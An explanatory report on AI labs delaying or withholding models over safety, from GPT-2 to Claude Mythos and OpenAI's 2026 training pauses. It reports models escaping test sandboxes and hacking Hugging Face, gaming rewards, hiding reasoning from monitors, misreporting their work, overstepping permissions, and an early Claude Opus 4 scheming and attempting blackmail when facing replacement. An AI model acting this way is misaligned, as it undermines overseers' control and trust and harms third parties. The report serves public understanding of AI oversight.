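# When AI labs hold back their own models: voluntary delays over safety and alignment

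## What counts as holding a model back?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two of the best known. These companies mostly decide for themselves when to train, use and sell a new model. Sometimes one of them delays a model, limits who may use it or drops it, and gives safety as the reason. Such a step counts as voluntary restraint if no law requires it.

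A lab can hold back a model's training or its release, and press reports often confuse the two. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported this as a pause in the release of Anthropic's latest model, though the delayed model did not exist yet. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) correctly described a delay in training, but its headline referred to a release. Anthropic had separately delayed the release of some other models, which made the confusion easier.

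### From pretraining to general release

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns its weights, the numbers that make it up, from a very large body of data. Delaying the start of pretraining affects more of a model's development than any later delay, because every later step moves back too. It doesn't affect existing models. Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's customers kept the models they already had. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026), the delay applied to pretraining and not to all of the company's research and development. Researchers can therefore keep improving their methods during the delay, which may make up for some of the lost weeks once the run begins.

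Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks and gets a reward when it passes a test. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, counts it among the techniques behind the recent rapid gains. It also causes some of the safety problems, because more capable models get better at gaming the reward, for instance by bypassing a safety guardrail when cheating scores higher. A developer can stop at this stage, but the pretrained model's weights already exist, so someone could steal them, and staff can run the half-finished model.

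Safety testing measures what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, and how it behaves when left to work. Much of it happens during training, on early versions. A lab can keep a model in testing for longer, but the model is still running during that time, and the tests themselves can go wrong. Johnson recalls that in the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta got out of internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. More time also doesn't guarantee better results. Mills's sources inside the labs told her that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

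Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without any public release. Outsiders overlook this stage most easily, and it can continue when a release is postponed. For example, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview went into internal use on February 24, 2026, and Anthropic published its report on the model on April 7, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the model's documentation. Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Meanwhile, its own staff had come to use the model "quite broadly", as Anthropic wrote in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, often with more freedom to act and less human involvement than they had given earlier models.

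A model can do a great deal of good or harm without being released. Mills points out that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. She adds that unreleased models were also responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told her.

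Internal use also matters because it may speed up the development of the next model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers increasingly using their best models to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. Using AI models to build more capable successors, which may then speed up the next round, is called recursive self-improvement. A lab that withholds a model from customers but uses it to build the next one has slowed its sales but may not have slowed its research.

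Two kinds of delay do apply at this stage. A developer can restrict its own staff's use of a model. Johnson quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. A developer can also adopt a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which it may not use a new model to improve later ones. Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days for models significantly more powerful than the last, and Nolan reports that Anthropic will try 14 days. Staff can still use the model for other work during the waiting period.

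A promise not to deploy a dangerous model may be much stronger than a promise not to sell it, or no stronger, depending on how *deploy* is defined. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on the governance of internal deployment, found that in most cases the term could cover more than a public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly included internal use.

The last two stages are limited access, in which a developer lets chosen outsiders use the model, and general release, in which any customer can use it. Holding a model at the limited stage keeps it from the public but doesn't restrict what the developer or its partners do with it.

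### Misuse, alignment and stolen weights

Labs give three main reasons for waiting, and each calls for a different kind of work.

Misuse is harm that people do with a model. Anthropic withheld Mythos for this reason, because it was so good at finding security holes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that, had it been released, anyone with a credit card could have attacked essentially all the software on Earth. The danger of misuse depends on who has the model, so choosing the users helps a lot. Partners who defend software can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. The other remedy is a better filter. Anthropic paused the general release of several new models in 2026 because its misuse classifiers, programs that detect harmful use, were not yet good enough for models of that strength.

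Alignment is how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend, including honesty and staying within its permissions. Harm from misalignment comes from the model itself, so it can affect a trustworthy customer as easily as a criminal. The main example is GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI scrapped in September 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Vetting users would not have fixed this. Amodei also separates misuse from loss of control in his essay. He says misuse depends on the safeguards a developer puts in place and how it tests them, while loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains a model, how well it can examine the model's inner workings, and whether it will hold the model back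 when something looks wrong. Misalignment therefore calls for different training, closer monitoring and tighter limits on what the model can reach, as much inside the company as outside it.

It is hard to say when alignment is good enough. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos, gives the rate of destructive actions as 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier. Yet Anthropic argued that the rare failures had become more serious, because a more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong. A lab could therefore improve its scores with every model and still have stronger reasons to delay release each time.

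The security of the weights is a separate matter. A thief who copies them can run the model on other computers without the developer's filters or monitoring, whatever the developer has decided about release. Preventing theft requires guarding the files, the machines and the people with access, rather than building a better classifier or a more honest model. A lab worried about theft might delay pretraining in particular, since nobody can steal weights that do not exist yet. Amodei gave weight security and alignment as his two reasons for moving the start to January.

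### Delay, staged release, cancellation, pause

In a plain delay, the developer releases the same model later. In a staged release, the developer gives access in steps, by model size, user group or feature, with checks between the steps. Some people use the model from the start, and the developer learns from how they use it. Mythos fits neither description neatly. A group of partners got access, but Anthropic spoke of using what it learned for the release of future Claude models, and did not present the partners' access as a first step towards selling Mythos itself.

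Cancelling a release is the most drastic choice for the product, because the model never comes out, but it may affect the lab's progress less than a delay at an earlier stage. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the GPT-6.1 Astra decision a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release. Zeff added that the company would turn to the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable, so customers lost one model but could expect a stronger one later. A lab can also keep using a cancelled model internally unless it separately decides to stop.

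A training pause interrupts model development. OpenAI announced one the week before it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, and said it would resume training its most advanced models only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Such a pause holds back capabilities that nobody inside or outside the company has yet, but it does not withdraw models already in use.

Pacing is broader than any of these. It means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei argued for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, and in the November essay he still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. A single delay may be part of pacing, but only if the lab does not make up the time afterwards.

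### Three tests

Many models arrive late, and most of the reasons have nothing to do with safety. A case counts as voluntary restraint only if the developer could have gone ahead, the law did not forbid it, and safety was a real reason rather than a cover for a shortage of computing power or an unfinished product.

GPT-6.1 Astra passes the test of ability fairly easily, because the model existed and OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. There is less evidence for Anthropic's postponed training run, because the original November date comes from Amodei. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had just raised $81 billion on the stock market, so money was not the obstacle. It is harder to know whether Anthropic had the chips and engineers ready for a November start.

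A delay is voluntary here if the law did not require it. Charnock and colleagues list rules in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to file periodic reports, but a duty to report does not in itself stop a developer from going ahead. Companies can also face pressure short of law. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra became public the day before AI executives were to meet President Trump in Washington, and Beaumont noted that the industry faced new demands for accountability at the time. A company that gives way to such pressure still acts voluntarily in this sense, though it may deserve less credit.

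Companies also set rules for themselves in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities or risks call for which safeguards, or for a halt. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. A halt under a company's own framework is also voluntary, since the company wrote the framework and can rewrite it. According to *Overview*, Anthropic restricted Mythos because of the model's hacking ability, and Anthropic's framework did not require the restriction.

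The test of motive is the hardest to apply from outside the company. A lab may delay a model because it lacks chips, because the model is disappointing or because it is dangerous, but in each case the public sees only that no new model has appeared. The company holds the records that would show the reason, such as test results, computing schedules and meeting minutes, and it has a strong incentive to say the reason was safety.

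Motives also overlap, because a model that misreports its own work and oversteps its permissions is both unsafe and a poor product. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", and an engineer might say the same of a model with bugs. A fair test is whether the safety problem alone would have stopped the developer. But that question is hypothetical, and even people inside the company might disagree about the answer.

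What a lab sacrifices by delaying is also an unclear sign of its sincerity. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after it announced the training delay, according to Nolan, at a time when safety campaigners were publicly attacking the company. The rise means we can't assume the announcement hurt Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the delay was insincere, since share prices move for many reasons and a sincere decision can also be popular. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own near-term disadvantage and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions "in ways that are not obvious".

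Some evidence is stronger than a company's bare statement of its motive. OpenAI named two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse than its predecessor. Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build its models to work such as alignment and security, which is a large change to make only for appearances. But both accounts come from the companies themselves. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access like an employee's, could in principle check such accounts against the lab's records. Johnson reports that Anthropic has brought in METR, SecureBio and Accenture on those terms.

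## Which models did labs hold back between 2019 and mid-2026?

Labs had been holding models back on safety grounds for seven years before OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. Ten cases from before July 2026 are fairly well known. In most of them, the main evidence for why the lab waited is its own account, so the dates are usually more certain than the motives.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. It came in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, and at first OpenAI published only the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, says the company held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse. OpenAI also withheld the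 code and the training data, which Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) called an unusual step.

OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model on November 5, almost nine months after the announcement. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that OpenAI used the time between stages for research, both in-house and with outside partners. Four research institutions had access to the full model before the public did, and OpenAI built a detector for machine-written text.

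The results were not very reassuring. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times, though a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune the model (train it further on a small body of text) to produce white supremacist or jihadist Islamist propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a useful detector would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

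Two other findings favoured release. When the Cornell team asked people to rate the text's credibility out of ten, the full model scored 6.91, only slightly more than the 6.72 for the version already released. And although OpenAI had learned that misuse was possible and hard to detect, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing. The company admitted that it could not know of every threat.

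By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version five times as large. Later that month, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter replica. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released models larger than GPT-2 since August, but said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. By that account, OpenAI waited the last few months more to set a precedent than to keep a dangerous tool out of circulation.

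Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that researchers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that somebody had to create them. The practice spread for a while. Etzioni's institute released its own text generator, Grover, in stages, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its model.

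### Google's LaMDA and Imagen

Google had a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT. It presented LaMDA, a language model for conversation, at its developer conference in May 2021, but did not let the public use it. Google was mainly worried that the model might state falsehoods with confidence or produce offensive text. Its researchers spent part of the time training LaMDA to give safer answers and to check its claims against outside sources, and described this work in a paper in early 2022. That August, the company let small groups of Americans try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, which limited them to a few narrow exercises, including a conversation about dogs.

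Google's reputation was also at stake. In December 2022, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told a staff meeting that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose. Concern about reputation can delay a release just as concern about harm can, but it fades faster once waiting would hurt the company's reputation more than releasing.

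OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it became enormously popular. In January 2023, The New York Times reported that Google had discussed, in an internal presentation, recalibrating the amount of risk it would accept in releasing AI. Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, on February 6. It began letting people in the United States and Britain sign up on March 21, 22 months after it first presented LaMDA and less than four months after ChatGPT's release. This is the clearest case in the period of a rival ending a lab's restraint, because Google had no comparable technical breakthrough in those months to explain the change.

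Google announced Imagen, its model for making pictures from written descriptions, in May 2022 but published neither the code nor a public demonstration. Its researchers gave two reasons: people could misuse the model, and its training data, collected from the web, contained pornography, racist language and harmful stereotypes, some of which the model had picked up.

Rivals released their image generators sooner. By the end of September, anyone could use OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or download Stability AI's Stable Diffusion. Stability AI had also planned a staged release, hosting the model on its own servers before publishing the weights, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened.

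In November 2022 Google let testers use Imagen to design cities and cartoon monsters from fixed lists of options. It began a wider trial in its search engine in the autumn of 2023, and in February 2024 it added image generation to Bard with a successor model, Imagen 2. Google never openly released the original Imagen. Competition probably led Google to widen access sooner, but no single event did so as clearly as ChatGPT did for LaMDA.

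### The first Claude, and GPT-4

Anthropic also had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. According to *Core Views on AI Safety*, its March 2023 statement of aims, the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, which a public demonstration of a strong chatbot might have done.

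Anthropic worried that releasing Claude could set off a race, since even a harmless model can show competitors and investors what is possible. This concern had little to do with how Claude would behave or how people would use it, so better filters and more testing would not have helped. The delay could make sense only as long as nobody else released anything similar. Anthropic acknowledged this when it explained that it had begun to offer Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Businesses could apply for access from March 14, 2023, up to a year after Claude was trained.

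It is hard to say what the wait achieved. The rush that Anthropic had wanted to avoid began with ChatGPT, so the wait delayed it by some months at most. It is also unclear how soon Anthropic, a young company with few staff, could have turned Claude into a product for millions of people. But the decision fits the definition of voluntary restraint fairly well, since Anthropic had a working model that it could at least have shown to the public.

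GPT-4 came out on the same day as Claude. According to its system card, OpenAI had finished training the model in August 2022, about seven months earlier. OpenAI used the time to train GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests and to have more than 50 outside experts look for weaknesses in areas from cybersecurity to chemical weapons. One group of testers, the Alignment Research Center, found the model ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources without human help.

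It is unclear how much of the seven months counts as restraint. A lab has to turn a freshly pretrained model into a usable assistant anyway, and much of that work also makes the model safer. Some people also used GPT-4 before the official launch. Microsoft confirmed on the day of release that the chatbot in its search engine Bing had been running an early version since February.

The system card also describes OpenAI's worry about what it called acceleration risk, the danger that a release would make labs race one another and let safety standards slip. OpenAI gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch. It also asked expert forecasters how changes to the release, such as its timing or publicity, would affect that risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would a quieter announcement than the one for GPT-3, the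 previous model in the series.

OpenAI released GPT-4 without the extra six months. The forecasting exercise does not prove that it should have waited, because the system card does not give the size of the expected effect, and OpenAI described the method as experimental. A delay would also have had disadvantages for users that the forecasters were not weighing. Still, OpenAI had asked the forecasters whether more delay would slow the race, and it published their answer, which was yes, when it released the model. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but no major lab did so.

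### Voice Engine

A year after GPT-4, OpenAI held back a much narrower system, Voice Engine, which could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. OpenAI had first developed it in late 2022 and had already used it to make ChatGPT's preset voices. On March 29, 2024, the company announced that Voice Engine could clone any speaker. Only a small group of partners could use this ability, for instance to help a patient who had lost her speech talk in her own voice again.

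OpenAI's stated reason was the risk of impersonation, with elections due that year in the United States and many other countries. Two months earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. OpenAI required its partners to get each speaker's consent and to tell listeners that the voice was artificial. It added a watermark, a hidden signal that lets the company trace a recording. It also suggested that banks stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity.

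The elections passed without a general release, and in March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported that OpenAI was still limiting the tool to a small group. OpenAI kept waiting even though a rival, the start-up ElevenLabs, had been selling voice cloning since early 2023. Voice cloning was a side business for OpenAI, which may have made waiting easier than it was for Google with chatbots. Commercial interest may also have been weak. OpenAI did not announce what result would have led it to release the tool generally.

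### The delays of 2025

In mid-February 2025, days before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was due for release, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Dario Amodei that the model might help someone make a biological weapon. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in May that testers shut themselves in a Santa Cruz hotel room and worked on the problem with outside biosecurity experts. The testers offered to finish within 72 hours by going without sleep, but Amodei told them that they would do a poor job that way and should take longer.

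Anthropic sorted its models into levels under its safety framework. Every model it had released so far was at level 2, meaning the model might describe how to build such a weapon but no more usefully than a search engine. A level 3 model could significantly help a person with basic technical training to make or use one. It needed stronger protection against theft and misuse, and until this was ready Anthropic would have had to weaken the model, block some of its answers or not release it.

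After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was below level 3, and Anthropic released it later than planned, on February 24. Amodei called the delay "painful" because of the competition. The timing was also bad for him because he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. The delay lasted only days, but the release decision was based on a clear question, a written threshold and a test the model could have failed, unlike the decisions about LaMDA and Voice Engine.

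The next Anthropic case is the first in which the main concern was a model scheming against the people in charge of it. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that this version schemed and deceived more than any other frontier model Apollo had encountered. In Apollo's tests, it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms, all to undermine its developers' intentions.

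Apollo did not think this version was capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but it still advised "against deploying this model either internally or externally", in a passage of the system card that *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* reproduces. Anthropic replied that it had seen much the same behaviour itself, and attributed most of it to one severe flaw. The early version was too willing to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt, the text an operator uses to set up a model. Most of Apollo's tests used such instructions, and Anthropic had not yet fixed the flaw in the version Apollo tested.

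Anthropic released a later version of Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. It is unclear whether Apollo's advice delayed anything, since developers discard many intermediate versions during normal training and Anthropic had its own reasons to fix this one. The company released the model while some such behaviour remained. In a test described in the same system card, fictional emails showed that the model was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. On several occasions, the model tried to blackmail the engineer. The episode matters mostly because an outside group had examined a model's behaviour and recommended against using the model even inside the company.

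OpenAI's open-weight model was the last case of the year. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, so its developer cannot withdraw it or repair its safeguards later. OpenAI had promised the model for early summer. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it because the researchers had found something unexpected that he thought was worth the wait. That delay was not for safety. On July 11, with the release due the following week, he postponed it again for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas.

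OpenAI reported that in those weeks it fine-tuned the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, roughly as a well-equipped attacker would, and measured the result. Even this version stayed below the high-risk level in OpenAI's safety framework. On August 5 OpenAI released the weights under the name gpt-oss, about three weeks later than planned. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had published a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, on the day of Altman's second postponement, and some observers suspected that OpenAI wanted time to improve its own model. OpenAI did run the safety tests, but both motives may have played a part.

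### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic knew much more about the danger of Claude Mythos Preview than OpenAI had known about that of GPT-2. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's April 7 announcement, reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws previously unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, allowed an attacker to remotely crash any machine running it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

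Labs withheld LaMDA, Imagen and the first Claude from the public at first, which Mowshowitz overlooked when he called Mythos the first such model since GPT-2. His comparison of GPT-2 and Mythos is still sound. OpenAI held GPT-2 back as a general precaution because it did not know what the model might do, while Anthropic could point to actual flaws and working attacks when it held back Mythos.

Before any of this became public, Anthropic had also briefly delayed the model's widespread internal use over alignment concerns. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, and the company feared that it might damage internal systems. Staff spent 24 hours reviewing its alignment before allowing widespread use inside the company, which began on February 24. According to Anthropic, this was its first such review. The restriction over what other people might do with the model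 lasted months.

The first users outside Anthropic were 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others that maintain important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. It hoped eventually to release other models that were just as capable to everyone, once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous output. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first. Simon Willison, an independent software developer who was not among the partners, thought the risks were credible and called the extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off".

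The partners found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them. In the May 22 update to *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic reported that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. In a separate search of over 1,000 open-source projects, the model flagged 6,202 flaws it rated high or critical. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were that serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75.

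Anthropic said that the usual 90-day repair period had barely begun and that some repairs probably went uncounted. But it also reported that maintainers, many of them volunteers, could not keep up, and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. If the purpose of the wait was to fix vulnerabilities before similar models became common, nine weeks was too short for much of the world's open-source software. Large companies fared better; Mozilla, for example, had already fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox.

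On June 2, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It predicted that many other AI companies would have equally capable models within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. That prediction gave Anthropic a reason to help defenders quickly, but it also implied that keeping its own model private could protect the public only for a limited time.

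A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a new Mythos-class model, to all customers. It also released the same underlying model, with some safeguards removed, to a small group of defenders under the name Claude Mythos 5. In Fable 5, classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. They pass those requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that the classifiers would also catch some harmless requests.

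Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic took less than three months to go from a model that only a handful of organisations could have to a public version. On June 2 Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards that were good enough. A week later, on June 9, it called its safeguards robust enough for general release.

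There is an innocent explanation. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before the launch, and the final tests may have come in that week. The evidence was also fairly strong. Outside hackers, offered a reward, had spent more than 1,000 hours trying and failing to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. But Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic's April announcement had also set no measurable standard for how strong the safeguards had to be, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards had improved enough or Anthropic had lowered its standard.

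A shortage of computing power may also have contributed. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to remove the model from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks until it had more capacity. The April announcement had not mentioned capacity, but the system card said only that the decision was "largely" due to the model's hacking abilities.

Mythos Preview never went on general release. The public could first use a comparable model nine weeks after the announcement and fifteen weeks after internal use began. In October, security professionals still had to apply for a version with fewer blocks.

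Three days after the launch, Fable 5 went offline again, this time because of a US government order. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of the safeguards, and it barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that other public models could find the same minor flaws, and that such a standard would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. It trained a classifier to block the method and restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1. DW reported that OpenAI had also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. From then on, it was harder to tell which delays were voluntary.

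### Reasons and lengths compared

The table gives the main reason that each lab stated and the time until the public could use the model or a close successor.

| Model | Lab | Held back | Length | Main stated reason | What ended the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February to November 2019 | Almost 9 months | Misuse | Last planned stage; little sign of misuse |
| LaMDA | Google | May 2021 to March 2023 | 22 months | False or offensive answers; reputation | ChatGPT |
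| Imagen | Google | May 2022 to February 2024 | About 20 months | Misuse; harmful training data | Successor model; rivals already public |
| First Claude | Anthropic | Spring 2022 to March 2023 | Up to a year | Speeding up the race | Public models had nearly caught up |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | August 2022 to March 2023 | About 7 months | Misuse, model behaviour and the race | OpenAI finished its safety work |
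| Voice Engine | OpenAI | From March 2024 | More than a year | Misuse | Still limited in March 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | Days | Misuse | Tests put it below the threshold |
| Early Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | Spring 2025 | Unknown, perhaps none | Alignment | A later version replaced it |
| Open-weight model | OpenAI | July to August 2025 | About 3 weeks | Misuse | Tests put it below the threshold |
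| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April to June 2026 | 9 weeks | Misuse | New safeguards, in a successor model |

Misuse was the most common reason, though it was the main one in only five of the ten cases. It also contributed to the delays of Imagen and GPT-4. Scheming by the model was the main concern only with the early version of Claude Opus 4, which may not have been delayed.

Most of the delays ended within a year, and apart from Voice Engine they became much shorter after 2023. Stronger competition is one likely cause. Another is that labs tended to use the later delays for a definite task, such as testing a model against a written threshold, whereas Google in 2021 was waiting for chatbots in general to become more reliable.

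A rival's move clearly ended the wait for LaMDA and the first Claude, and probably helped end the wait for Imagen. All three cases date from around the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI kept to its schedule for GPT-2 after others had caught up, and it kept holding back Voice Engine while a competitor sold a similar product. In 2025 and 2026, the labs said they based their release decisions on their own tests and safeguards. Competition may have made them work faster without their saying so, and Amodei's complaint about a delay of a few days suggests that this pressure was strong.

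These are also only the cases that became public. The week of tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is known because people at Anthropic told a reporter about it, and companies are more likely to talk about the times they listened to their safety teams than the times they didn't.

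## Why did OpenAI pause training and cancel GPT-6.1 Astra?

In the ten earlier cases, labs held back models they had already trained. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI also paused some training, which it had never done over safety before, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It paused training again in September and canceled GPT-6.1 Astra three days later.

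### The attack on Hugging Face

The trouble began in July, when OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced, unreleased one. On their own initiative, the models escaped the closed test environment, reached the open internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), they had identified Hugging Face as a possible source of models and data they needed to complete the test.

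Anthropic and Meta disclosed hacks by their own models at around the same time, but those models already had internet access, which the companies had given them on purpose or by accident. As of mid-August, OpenAI's was the only reported case of a model escaping a closed test.

The models were apparently trying to get a good result, and nothing OpenAI has described suggests that they were trying to harm Hugging Face. But in pursuing a goal their developers had set, they used methods the developers had not allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra later showed a similar fault in ordinary work for users.

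OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that, judging by tests it ran afterwards, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI was running some of its most capable models in-house with less protection than it gave the public versions. It admitted part of this when it announced the first training pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It wrote that its monitoring had until then concentrated on internal deployment and the largest training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

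Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of executing code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item to decide what could safely resume. OpenAI did not pause training until later.

### The first pause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the highest of which is Critical. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, the model it later sold as GPT-6 Astra, might have reached that threshold in cybersecurity. Fortune reported that the framework committed the company to pausing development at that point to work out further safeguards. Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

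On August 18, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many other experiments with Astra, and other research related to hacking, had also stopped until staff could move them to more secure systems.

OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests, partly to learn whether the large run would be safe. It also continued the Astra experiments that already met the new security standard. It moved safety and alignment research to the secure systems first. Its list of halted work did not include pretraining, and it kept selling its existing products.

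The two-week pause was probably already over when OpenAI described it, because OpenAI used the past tense and contrasted it with the large run that "remains on hold". ABC News, however, wrote that OpenAI "would pause" some training, as if the pause had yet to start. If the pause was over, it began by August 4, some days before OpenAI made its finding about Astra. This fits Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), which reported that staff told the Black Hat security conference that week that the company was slowing its testing while it improved security. So the framework's rule on Critical models can hardly be the whole reason for the pause.

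OpenAI's explanation was slightly inconsistent. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in its announcement it named two developments that had made the work more urgent: first the attack, then the evidence about Astra. Most likely, the attack exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's research systems, and the prospect of a model much better at hacking made it dangerous to leave them unfixed.

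OpenAI set different conditions for restarting each part of the halted work. It resumed reinforcement learning on the models meant for release after strengthening its research systems, attacking them to look for weaknesses and extending its monitoring. The experiments with Astra could restart one by one as each met the security standard. For the largest run, OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, but it did not say how much would be enough or when it expected to have it. This open-ended hold may have mattered more than the two-week pause that most headlines covered, though it is unclear how long it lasted.

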